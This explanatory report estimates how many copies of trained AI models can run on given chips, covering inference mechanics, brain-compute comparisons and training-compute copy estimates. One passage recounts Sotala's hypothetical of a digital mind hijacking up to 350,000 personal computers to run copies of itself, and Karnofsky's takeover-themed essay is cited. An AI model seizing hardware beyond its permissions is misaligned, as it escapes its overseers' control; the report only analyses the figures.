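# The cost and throughput of running additional copies of trained AI models

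## What a copy of a model is and why copies were expected to be cheap

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the model turns input into output. The file's owner can run it on any suitable hardware and can run it many times at once, so one run can draft a contract while thousands of others debug code or answer customers. This report examines how many copies of a trained model can run on a given stock of chips, how fast each copy works, what it costs, and how much finished work the copies produce.

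Forecasts about AI depend heavily on how many copies of a model can be run. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of researchers are behind recent AI progress, and infers that at least as many human-level AI workers would speed it up substantially. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, looks at the economy instead and points out that companies can double the number of AI chips in a year, which is impossible for the human population.

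### How a model produces text

A language model processes and produces text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. One run of the model, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each new token usually needs its own pass, according to *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*. An answer of a thousand tokens therefore takes about a thousand passes, which run one after another because each depends on the token before.

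Input is easier to process than output because all of its tokens are available at the start, so the chip can process them in parallel. Engineers call this stage prefill. During prefill, the software saves intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache so that later passes can use the earlier text without recomputing it. In the next stage, called decoding, the model writes the output one token at a time, and each pass reads the cache and adds an entry to it.

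The speed at which a chip can run a model depends on its arithmetic rate and its memory bandwidth. The arithmetic rate is measured in FLOP/s, where a FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the chip can read from its main memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) applies both to Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights that uses about 32 billion of them for any one token. Each weight in use requires one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes roughly 64 billion FLOP, plus the work of relating it to the earlier text. At half a byte each, the trillion weights fill 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can read 576 terabytes per second, so reading all the weights takes about 0.9 milliseconds. Prefill spreads that read over thousands of input tokens, so its speed is limited by arithmetic. Decoding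 is usually limited by bandwidth, because it must repeat the read for every step of output.

This is why tokens per second can mean two different things. Throughput is the rate at which a chip, or a group of chips, produces tokens for all streams of work combined, while speed per copy is the rate for a single stream. An exercise in How To Scale Your Model shows how much the two can differ. It places a model with 30 billion weights on 16 of Google's TPU v5e chips and gives each stream a context of 8,192 tokens. With four streams, a step takes at least 2.5 milliseconds, so each stream gets at most 400 tokens per second, for a total of at most 1,600. With 256 streams, a step takes about 21 milliseconds, so each stream gets about 48 tokens per second, but the total rises to about 12,000.

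### One set of weights, many copies

A copy is an independent stream of work with its own context. An instance is one set of the weights, loaded on a chip or a group of chips. The two are easy to confuse, and doing so leads to large errors.

*Vesta* (2026) describes a commercial service as a scheduler and a collection of instances. The scheduler assigns each incoming request to an instance, which works on many requests at once. The batch size is the number of copies for which an instance computes the next token in the same step. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026) explains that the hardware reads the weights once per step for all the requests in the batch, and that new requests can join between steps as others finish. So an additional copy can usually use the weights already in memory.

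Each additional copy needs its own cache. In Epoch AI's example, a copy with about 8,500 tokens of context adds about 265 mebibytes to the 500 gigabytes of weights, or about one part in 1,800. On Epoch AI's theoretical figures, a single set of weights spread across the rack keeps gaining throughput until it serves about 870 copies. The rack's 13.4 terabytes of memory could hold only 26 sets of weights, so counting one copy per set would give a total more than thirty times too low.

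Kimi K2.6 is a favourable case because its designers compressed the cache. Llama 2 13B, an older model from Meta, has 26 gigabytes of weights and needs 6.7 gigabytes of cache for a single copy with 8,192 tokens of context, so four such caches take up more memory than the weights. *SLIM* (2026) gives the general rule that the memory left for caches limits the batch size, and that each cache grows as its copy reads and writes.

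A large enough batch can also reach the arithmetic limit. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) shows that in the simplest case (one chip, short contexts), there is a batch size at which reading the weights and doing the arithmetic take equally long. Adding copies beyond that size slows every copy down and saves no chip time per token. The operator then does better to load the weights again on other chips, so more copies require more instances only past this point.

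The literature uses the word "instance" in different ways. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses it for a model combined with a particular text in its context, that is, a copy. In *Where is the Mind?*, which is about which part of such a system might count as a mind, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) follow David Chalmers in separating a physical instance, the hardware running the model, from a virtual instance, the model as it takes part in one conversation. They separate the two because one chip can process many conversations in parallel, and one conversation can move between machines, with successive replies coming from New York, Texas and California. For the same reasons, the number of machines doesn't directly give the number of copies.

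### What Sotala and Bostrom expected

The idea that copies would be cheap is older than this machinery. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) surveyed the advantages a mind running on a computer might have over a human one, whether it was designed from scratch or "uploaded" by replicating a human brain in software.

Sotala distinguished serial from parallel computing power. A mind on a faster serial machine would think faster, and even a 10% advantage would give it more than an extra month of thinking in a year. But computers were gaining mostly in parallel power, which converts poorly into speed. He cited Amdahl's law, under which *n* processors speed up a job by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) if a fraction *f* of it can run in parallel. With 90% of the job parallel, a thousand processors make it less than ten times faster. Sotala thought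 the extra parallel power might instead give a mind something like a larger working memory, with more trains of thought running at once.

Sotala's case for copying began with the cost of producing a human worker. A child needs nine months of gestation and two or three decades of upbringing, and in the United States the first 18 years alone cost between $216,000 and $252,000. Copying a digital mind would be quick and would cost nothing beyond access to the hardware that runs the copy. The available hardware would limit the number of digital minds, much as food and medicine limit the human population. Drawing on the economist Robin Hanson, Sotala added that owners would keep making copies as long as a copy earned more than its upkeep, which could push wages down to the price of the hardware.

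Sotala also estimated how many copies of itself a digital mind could run on hijacked personal computers. He assumed that each copy needs 10¹³ FLOP/s and that the mind could hijack as many machines as the best malware authors of the day. The highest estimate he cited for such a network was 350,000 machines. Folding@home, a volunteer computing project, was then getting around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s from 290,000 machines, and Sotala allowed for personal computers a hundred times as powerful. At that rate, 350,000 machines would supply about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, enough for his figure of 12,000 copies.

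That answer depends almost entirely on the 10¹³ figure. Other estimates in the same paper say a designed AI would need 10¹¹ or 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which would change the 12,000 copies to 1.2 million or 1,200. At 10¹⁸, the low end of the range he cited for an uploaded brain, the whole network could not run a single copy in real time. The calculation also counts only arithmetic and omits memory, where most of the sharing between copies of a language model occurs.

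Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the ratios that people still quote. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints his list, which starts with the speed of the elements. Neurons peak at about 200 Hz, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 GHz, ten million times faster. Bostrom inferred that anything the brain does in under a second cannot involve much more than a hundred sequential steps, so the brain has to rely on massive parallelism. He also inferred that a mind that added fast sequential processing could use many algorithms that do not parallelise well. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the book, shortens this to the claim that digital components are ten million times faster. That ratio compares only the parts, and how much faster a machine thinks also depends on how many operations a thought takes and whether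 the elements are comparable at all.

Bostrom next considered how signal speed limits a system's size. Nerve fibres carry impulses at 120 metres per second or less, while light travels at 300 million metres per second. If any two points in a system must be able to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has 5 milliseconds each way, and a nerve impulse can travel at most 60 centimetres in that time. A sphere 60 centimetres wide holds about 0.11 cubic metres. An electronic system could meet the same condition at 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, the volume of a dwarf planet. A larger system could also contain more computing elements. A skull holds somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons, whereas a computer can fill a warehouse and connect to more machines by cable.

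Bostrom also thought reliability would help. Transistors fail less often than neurons, so a digital mind could use less of the redundancy that noisy parts require, and it wouldn't tire after a few hours or decay after a few decades. These claims are about components, and a service built from thousands of chips can still break down.

Bostrom listed duplication among the advantages of software. A program could quickly be copied with high fidelity as many times as the available hardware allowed, whereas a new human starts out helpless and remembers nothing that its parents learned. He also expected that identical programs with a common goal, a "copy clan", would escape the coordination problems of human groups, and that a billion copies could synchronise their databases so that anything one had learned in the past hour was available to all of them.

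He wrote all this before large language models existed and had no running system to measure. He also conceded that the brain's computing power still compared favourably with that of computers in 2014. Duplication has since gone further than he described, because copies can share one set of weights. His description of shared memory fits language models less well. A model's weights stay fixed while it works, and anything a copy picks up stays in its own context, where other copies cannot access it unless someone passes it on.

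### The chain of the estimate

Sotala's count needed a figure for the computing power of a mind, which nobody could measure. Language models make a better unit available, because anyone can count tokens. In one line, the estimate is:

**finished tasks per second = chips × tokens per chip-second ÷ tokens per finished task**

Dividing the same product by the speed per copy gives the number of copies at work at any moment.

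Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in the autumn of 2025 follows this form. It puts the company's hardware for running models at the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Based on a hardware calculation and usage statistics, it puts the output of GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, at about 19 trillion tokens a day, or about 460 tokens per second per chip. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, so this throughput would be enough for 220 to 2,200 such tasks per second. It would also be enough to run roughly six million copies at once at 35 tokens per second each, about the speed users of such services were getting in 2026.

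Every link needs a correction. OpenAI owned more than twice as many chips as the figure suggests, but devoted more than half of its computing power to training and experiments. The chips that did serve users achieved, on Epoch AI's assumption, only 5% to 30% of their peak arithmetic rate. Failed attempts at a task use up tokens too. Epoch AI's own conversion into human-equivalent workers has a median of 7 million and a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and even that width does not reach down to the older method's answer: the same computing power divided by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a human brain yields about 100,000 workers. (Epoch AI calls this 500 times smaller than its own estimate, though 7 million is only seventy times 100,000.)

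Comparing a chip with a brain is still the natural first step, since the early estimates began there and Bostrom's ratios need testing. The computing power used to train a model then gives a quick estimate of how many copies the same chips could run. A more detailed estimate requires the chip time and money used per token, the number of contexts that fit into memory, the speed chosen for each copy, and a check against a running service. That estimate must then be reduced to account for start-up time, faults and errors that all copies share. The next steps are to calculate the price of a finished task and scale the results up to a whole fleet. The last step is to consider many copies working on a single project, where Amdahl's law applies however many chips there are.

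## Comparing a chip with a brain

By Bostrom's comparison of clock speeds, a microprocessor is ten million times faster than a neuron. A leading AI chip does about as much arithmetic per second as a well-known estimate assigns to the whole brain, and it draws dozens of times as much power. The clock and arithmetic ratios conflict, because a chip that only matches one brain in arithmetic could run one brain's worth of thought at normal speed, not at ten million times normal speed.

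### Speed

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expected a future AI more capable than Nobel laureates to take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. That is far slower than if each clock cycle were a step of thought, in which case a machine could do nearly four months of human thinking every second. He based his estimate on the systems of the day, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. For a page of 500 words, 20 seconds means about 33 tokens per second. His range then implies that a person takes between three minutes and half an hour to write the same page.

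Leading models have become somewhat faster since then. In October 2026 the five highest-ranked entries in Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, a table of measurements of AI services, generated 64 to 97 tokens per second. Someone typing 60 words a minute produces about 1.3 tokens per second, so these models write roughly 50 to 70 times faster. They are 190 to 290 times faster than a person composing a report at 15 words a minute. Much of the variation in such ratios comes from which human writing speed is used for comparison.

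These speeds exclude the wait before a reply begins. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* defines output speed as the tokens received per second after the first part of the reply arrives. Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's leading models, took 4.7 seconds to begin its reply at a low reasoning setting and 644 seconds at the highest, where it reasons at length before answering. At the highest setting, an answer of 500 tokens, or 375 words, would take about 650 seconds in total, or 35 words a minute. The typist would type the same answer in less time, but would also need time to think.

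In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei repeats the figure of 10 to 100 times human speed, but adds that the physical world or other software may respond too slowly for a copy to use that speed. Elsewhere he writes that AI systems can work hundreds of times faster than people, but that they can take only ten actions for each action a person takes.

The ratio of clock speeds overstates how much faster a chip writes than a person, because the chip uses far more cycles per token. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes 79 tokens per second at its highest setting, which on a 2 GHz chip is about 25 million cycles per token. A neuron firing at its peak rate of 200 Hz fires only 150 times while a human typist produces a token. The chip therefore uses about 170,000 times as many cycles per token, which reduces its ten-million-fold advantage in clock speed to about a 60-fold advantage in writing speed.

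A chip spends some of these cycles reusing a small number of arithmetic units. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each synapse stores its own strength and acts on signals locally, and all of them can work at once. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 2 GHz does 500,000 FLOP per cycle, enough to apply 250,000 weights at two FLOP each. If a model uses 37 billion weights for each token, that chip needs about 150,000 cycles per token even if it wastes none.

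Fetching the weights takes much longer. At one byte each, 37 billion weights fill 37 gigabytes. Each chip in the GB200 rack described earlier reads 8 terabytes per second, so one chip would need 4.6 milliseconds, or about nine million cycles, to read them all. A model's dozens of layers of calculation add further delay because each layer needs the result of the one before. Extra chips can split the work within a layer, but they can't start the next layer early, and they lose time exchanging results.

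A layer is probably a better match for a neuron's firing than a clock cycle. A model with 60 layers that writes 79 tokens per second passes through about 4,700 layers a second, 47 times Bostrom's limit of roughly a hundred sequential steps a second for the brain. This is close to the observed ratio. The agreement may be partly luck, since a layer contains several operations that must run in order, and nobody knows how many neural steps correspond to a token.

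Results from the chipmaker Cerebras suggest how much fetching weights from separate memory chips slows a model down. According to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026), Cerebras ran Kimi K2.6 at 981 tokens per second, 6.7 times the speed of the next-fastest cloud provider and 23 times the median. Cerebras avoids the fetching by spreading the weights over about 20 machines and keeping them in memory on the processors themselves. It also used speculative decoding, in which software drafts several tokens ahead and the model checks them together, so the memory design doesn't account for the whole gain.

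At 981 tokens per second, the model writes more than 700 times as fast as the typist. It also read 10,000 tokens of input, reasoned about them and wrote a 500-token answer in 5.6 seconds. A person reading 250 words a minute would need half an hour just to read the input. Amodei's range therefore describes common services, and the hardware can run models faster if an operator chooses.

### Arithmetic

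The usual figure for the brain comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a brain can, given the right software.

He put most weight on a count of the brain's signals. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, and he took each of them to fire between 0.1 and 1 times per second. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that means 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross a synapse every second. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal:

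**10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per signal = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s**

A model of the brain must also compute when each neuron fires. At 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron, this gives the same range again. Carlsmith thought learning would plausibly fit within that range too, although he called it a significant source of uncertainty. He guessed that the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that spread slowly between cells, would add little. Earlier writers who counted signals estimated between 10¹² and 10¹⁷ operations per second, differing mainly over the number of synapses and the firing rate. Their rough agreement is weak support, since they would all be wrong if synaptic signals were the wrong thing to count.

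Another of Carlsmith's methods starts with a part of the brain that computers can already imitate and scales up the computation required to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does 10⁹ calculations per second, which gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. More recent neural networks that predict the retina's output need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

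Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computing power from the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. He began with a network that uses 10⁹ FLOP to classify an image and assumed that it handled ten images per second. He then guessed what share of the visual cortex does comparable work, and how much more arithmetic the network would need to match a person. Depending on the guesses, his estimate for the brain ranges from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith (2020) calls these guesses "very made-up" in his summary of the work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*.

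Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, gives a much looser limit. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so an ideal computer running on the brain's power could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith didn't treat this as a strict ceiling, because the brain may not compute with operations of that kind. He also quoted, without checking them, estimates based on how fast the brain moves information, which ranged from 10¹⁴ or less to 3 × 10¹⁷. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹.

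An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, roughly Carlsmith's figure for the brain, but running one copy of a model takes far less computation. A model that uses 37 billion weights per token, at two FLOP per weight, needs 74 billion FLOP for each token. At 21 tokens per second, a copy needs about 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, some 600 times less than Carlsmith's figure. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* describes a larger and faster model from 2026, which uses 49 billion weights per token and writes 78.1 tokens per second. A copy of it needs about 7.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s, 130 times less than Carlsmith's figure.

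In practice, an H100 could run far fewer than 600 copies of the smaller model. At the 5% to 30% of peak that Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI's chips, it would have enough usable arithmetic for roughly 30 to 190, which is still far more than one copy per chip.

A copy's FLOP/s depends on its speed as well as its size, so a faster copy scores higher on this measure without being any more capable. The comparison therefore doesn't mean that a model has a 600th of a person's ability. K2 Horizon, which uses 23 billion weights per token, wrote 681 tokens per second when Artificial Analysis measured it, so each copy did about four times as much arithmetic per second as a copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Yet K2 Horizon scored 18 on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 23.

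The brain's figure doesn't measure ability either. Carlsmith assumed that all human brains need roughly the same amount of arithmetic, although people differ enormously in what they can do. His figure also leaves out the computation needed to acquire an ability. He gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP per image but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

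### Energy

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. An H100 has a rated maximum of 700 watts, and if the rest of the server, the network and the cooling double that, each chip accounts for 1,400 watts. An artificial worker running on one chip would then use 70 times as much power as a human brain.

That ratio is only as reliable as the estimate of how much computation the brain's work takes. If it takes 10¹³ FLOP/s, one chip can do the work of 100 brains while using less power than those brains do. If it takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, matching one brain requires 100 chips and 140 kilowatts.

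The larger mistake is to attribute the chip's whole power draw to one copy. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI, 460 tokens per second per chip and 35 per copy, imply that each chip runs about 13 copies at once. Each copy therefore uses a little over 100 of the chip's 1,400 watts, about five times what a brain uses. But a copy also writes 26 times as fast as the typist, so a token takes about 3 joules on the chip and 15 joules in the typist's brain. The chip therefore uses about a fifth as much energy per token as the brain, even though it draws 70 times as much power.

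It would be a mistake to rely heavily on that reversal, because a model spends many of its tokens on failed attempts and on reasoning the user never sees. The 15 joules for the typist exclude the energy used by the rest of the body and by the office. Each copy's share of the power also grows when demand is low, because fewer copies share a chip that is still switched on. Measurements of running services are a better guide than any of these ratios.

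### A yardstick for systems that don't exist yet

The brain comparison made most sense when nobody had a capable AI system to measure. The brain was the only known example of something that could do the whole range of human cognitive work, and even a rough estimate of its computing power could show whether hardware was the main obstacle to building such a system. In 2020 a V100, an Nvidia chip that cost about $10,000, performed up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, performed about 4 × 10¹⁷, more than the top of Carlsmith's main range. If his estimates were anywhere near right, the main obstacle was software and the training needed to produce it, and an error of a factor of 100 would hardly have changed that conclusion.

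The same error makes the comparison nearly useless for counting copies, because ten thousand H100s equal a million brains at 10¹³ FLOP/s per brain but only 100 brains at 10¹⁷. Neuroscience may not narrow the range soon. Researchers had mapped the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* by 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, they still could not accurately simulate the worm's behavior across a wide range of conditions. Experts also disagreed about whether to start from simple models of neurons and require evidence for adding detail, or to start from the full biology and require evidence for leaving anything out.

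The estimate may also give too few copies. Carlsmith compared his task to studying an existing bridge to learn how many bricks would be enough for another, which doesn't reveal the smallest number that would do. If a model can do the work with less computation than his figure, dividing a stock of chips by that figure undercounts the copies they could run. The difference might be small for some tasks, because Carlsmith reported that the AI researcher Paul Christiano expected the brain to perform at least some of them with close to the greatest possible efficiency, using most of its resources. Nobody can measure the difference by counting tokens for tasks that no model can yet do.

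Ignoring memory causes an error in the opposite direction. Carlsmith assumed that a computer would have enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy, and warned that his figures alone aren't enough to determine which real machines would suffice. Storing the strengths of all the synapses in Eugene Izhikevich's large brain simulation would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

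Storing 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses at even one byte each would take 100 to 1,000 terabytes. The GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory, so one set of brain-scale weights would fill between 7 and 75 racks, or roughly 540 to 5,400 chips. Additional copies could share those weights, but running even the first copy would require holding the full set in memory.

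## Estimating the number of copies from training compute

The chips that trained a model can run it afterwards. Training takes far more computation than running a single copy, so a developer that has just finished a training run has the hardware to run a great many copies. Their number can be estimated, without any knowledge of the brain, from the amount of computation in the training run, the length of the run and the computation per token.

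### Davidson's estimate for GPT-4

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did the calculation for GPT-4 in a footnote to *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence. He took an outside estimate that training GPT-4 required 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and assumed that it lasted about four months. At 115 days, or roughly ten million seconds, the chips must have delivered:

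**3 × 10²⁵ FLOP ÷ 10⁷ seconds = 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s**

OpenAI hadn't published GPT-4's size, so Davidson assumed that the company had followed the Chinchilla rule. Researchers at DeepMind had found that, for a given amount of training computation, a model performs best with about 20 training tokens per weight. For 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the rule implies about 500 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens. A forward pass through a model of that size takes about 10¹² FLOP, so the chips could produce:

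**3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s ÷ 10¹² FLOP per token = 3 million tokens per second**

That is 300,000 copies at ten tokens per second each. Davidson noted that the copies would share sets of weights but did not account for their caches.

*Counting AGIs* reprints the calculation and changes the first line to Epoch AI's later estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but leaves the answer at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Spread over 115 days, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is only 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, enough for 200,000 copies if a token still took 10¹² FLOP.

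### Why model size cancels

Davidson had to guess GPT-4's size, but the answer depends on it less than it seems to. Suppose a model has *N* weights and trains on *D* tokens for *T* seconds. A forward pass takes about 2*N* FLOP per token. During training, a second calculation runs backwards through the model to work out how each weight should change, and this takes about 4*N* more. The whole run therefore takes about 6*ND* FLOP, and the chips deliver 6*ND*/*T* FLOP/s. Writing a token takes only the forward pass, so the same chips can write:

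**tokens per second = (6*ND* ÷ *T*) ÷ 2*N* = 3*D* ÷ *T***

If each copy writes *r* tokens per second, then:

**copies = 3*D* ÷ (*T* × *r*)**

*N* cancels because a model with twice as many weights takes twice as much compute to run, but also took twice as many chips to train on the same data in the same time. In the time it took to train the model, the chips could generate three times as much text as it was trained on. With Davidson's numbers, 3 × 10¹³ divided by 10⁷ and then by 10 again gives 300,000. The result also holds for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, as long as *N* counts just those weights.

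*Counting AGIs* prints the training requirement as 2*ND*, which covers only the forward pass. Using that formula throughout would omit the factor of three and give *D*/(*Tr*).

For a given run length and speed per copy, the number of copies grows with the amount of training data. Davidson supposed that a future GPT-5 would have ten times as many weights as GPT-4 and ten times as much training data, and that GPT-6 would repeat the step. These were hypothetical models, not the products OpenAI later released under those names. Each step takes 100 times as much computation for training but only ten times as much to generate a token, so the number of copies rises tenfold, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

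Davidson's GPT-6 would need a quadrillion training tokens. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that developers will have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030, counting images, video, audio and repeated use of data. With a 100-day training run and ten tokens per second per copy, the ends of this range correspond to 14 million and 690 million copies. His estimate of 30 million copies is near the low end. Text written by AI models could raise these limits if it proves good enough to train on.

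The length of the training run affects the estimate less. Epoch AI assumed that one of OpenAI's later models trained for between 90 and 165 days. With Davidson's 10 trillion tokens, a 90-day run gives about 390,000 copies and a 165-day run about 210,000, because a longer run needs fewer chips to do the same amount of training.

Lukas Finnveden used similar reasoning at a far larger scale in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*. He put the world's stock of AI chips at 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s and supposed that a quarter of it trained one model for a year. He estimated that the same hardware could then generate 23 million tokens per second, enough for about 500,000 copies at 50 tokens per second. The formula above gives 31 million tokens per second, assuming 20 training tokens per weight, which is reasonably close for such rough estimates.

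Finnveden also considered what happens if human-level AI requires a much smaller training run. The training chips could then run fewer copies, but they would also be a smaller share of the world's chips, leaving more for the developer to buy or rent.

### Where the larger estimates come from

Other estimates range from a few thousand copies to several billion. Nearly all of this variation comes from a handful of assumptions, which the formula helps to separate.

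Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* considers a human-level AI that takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run. Karnofsky based both figures on a report by Ajeya Cotra that used brains to estimate how much computation such a system would need. The computation used for training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which Karnofsky described as enough to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

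That is about a thousand times Davidson's figure for GPT-4. Karnofsky's training run is 33,000 times as large, but each copy needs ten times as much computation per second, and he spread the budget over a year instead of four months. If his model had trained for 100 days, the chips used to train it could run more than a billion copies at once.

Karnofsky didn't assume that the system would be a language model. If it were one, and each copy wrote ten tokens per second, his figures would require 33 quadrillion training tokens, which is more than Epoch AI's upper limit for 2030. At one token per second, they would require 3.3 quadrillion, well within Epoch's range.

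In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted "perhaps 100 million human-equivalents". He equated a person's inner monologue with 100 tokens a minute, or about 1.7 per second, so his 100 million workers would produce 170 million tokens per second. Davidson's 30 million copies of GPT-6 would produce more, at 300 million tokens per second. Aschenbrenner also counted all the chips he expected companies to use for running models, not just those left over from training.

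In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expects the training hardware to run "millions of instances" by about 2027. At his implied speed of about 33 tokens per second, and with a 100-day training run, every million copies requires 96 trillion training tokens. About four million copies would therefore require roughly the number of tokens at the bottom of Epoch AI's range. *Counting AGIs* multiplies his number of copies by how much faster they work than people and gets hundreds of millions of human equivalents.

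*Counting AGIs* also makes estimates of its own. For about 2030, its main methods give answers that differ by a factor of several hundred thousand:

| Method in *Counting AGIs* | Main assumption | Copies around 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Training costs 900 billion times as much as one token, as for GPT-3 | 7,800 to 90,000 |
| Human brain | Each copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 22 million |
| Chip output | 102 million H100-equivalents run a model 100 times the size of GPT-4 | 20 million to 225 million |
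| Flat running costs | A token costs no more than it did for GPT-4 | 6.1 billion |

The fixed-ratio method produces the same number of copies for every training run, however large, which the essay calls a "curious result". Training computation divided by the computation for one token equals 3*D*, where *D* is the number of training tokens. Fixing the ratio at 900 billion therefore fixes the training data at 300 billion tokens, the amount used for GPT-3, and any extra computation has to go into a larger model. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need a model with more than 10¹⁷ weights. *Counting AGIs* describes this as its least appealing method.

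The method that holds computation per token constant errs in the opposite direction. It starts from an estimate that ChatGPT was producing 9 million tokens per second, then scales that output with training computation, which grows about 9,000-fold by 2030. Training data would therefore also have to grow 9,000-fold, taking Davidson's 10 trillion tokens to 90 quadrillion, more than four times Epoch AI's upper limit.

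Running costs could instead fall faster than training costs. Aschenbrenner expected costs to stay roughly flat, partly because GPT-4 cost less to use than GPT-3 had when it was released. But an improvement that makes training and running cheaper by the same factor does not change the ratio between their costs. Only savings specific to running would increase the formula's estimate of the number of copies.

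The chip method avoids this problem because it starts from hardware. *Counting AGIs* assumes that an H100 can produce 256 tokens per second from GPT-4, and divides that rate by 100 for the larger model. It then averages its estimates across all methods and years and gets 2.8 billion copies, or 61 million without the ten highest and ten lowest estimates. Neither average means much, because the methods rest on incompatible assumptions about the same model.

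### The human yardstick

Turning tokens per second into a number of workers requires a token rate for a person. *Counting AGIs* compares four, and the choice changes the result more than elevenfold. For the 3 million tokens per second that Davidson calculated, they give:

| Human activity used as the yardstick | Tokens per second | Human equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, thinking and speaking, at ten words per second | 13.33 | 225,000 |
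| Reading, at 238 words per minute | 5.28 | 568,000 |
| Inner monologue, at 100 tokens per minute | 1.66 | 1.8 million |
| Typing, at 52 words per minute | 1.16 | 2.6 million |

Davidson's essay uses ten tokens per second. In an interview, he instead said ten words per second, which gives the figure of 13.33 tokens per second that *Counting AGIs* treats as a deliberate overestimate. *Ultra Instinct* (2025) suggests a rate even lower than typing speed. It cites an estimate that people consciously perceive only 10 bits per second, which equals one token per second if the vocabulary has 1,024 tokens. At that rate, Davidson's hardware would match 3 million people.

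None of these rates measures how much useful thinking a person does. Typing speed leaves out everything the typist considers and rejects. Reading speed is a rate of input, but the calculation compares it with a model's output, and models read much faster than they write. Karnofsky avoided token rates by using the brain's FLOP/s, but Carlsmith's range for that figure is far wider than elevenfold.

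Davidson converted tokens per second into human experts by definition, calling an AI "expert-human level" if each forward pass produced as much useful output as a tenth of a second of an expert's thought. Ten tokens per second then equals one expert. He didn't claim that GPT-4 met this standard, but he argued that if GPT-6 did, OpenAI could go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. He added that the company could choose between running 10 million copies at human speed and 100,000 at a hundred times human speed. On real hardware, however, total throughput falls when each copy runs faster.

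### Whether the chips are as productive, and whether they are free

Davidson's 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s is the rate the chips achieved during training, which is below their peak. His estimate therefore assumes that they would achieve the same rate when running copies. Training processes many tokens in parallel, much as prefill does, whereas decoding usually leaves arithmetic units idle while data arrives from memory. If the chips reached 40% of their peak in training but only 5% to 30% when running copies, the range Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI's service, the estimate would fall from 300,000 copies to between 37,500 and 225,000.

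The formula also counts every forward pass as output, although copies must process input too. At its peak arithmetic rate, the GB200 rack could process about 11 million tokens per second with Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI expects it to generate about 400,000 output tokens per second in practice if each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The rack would then process 3.6 million tokens per second in total, about a third of the theoretical figure, and only one in nine would be output.

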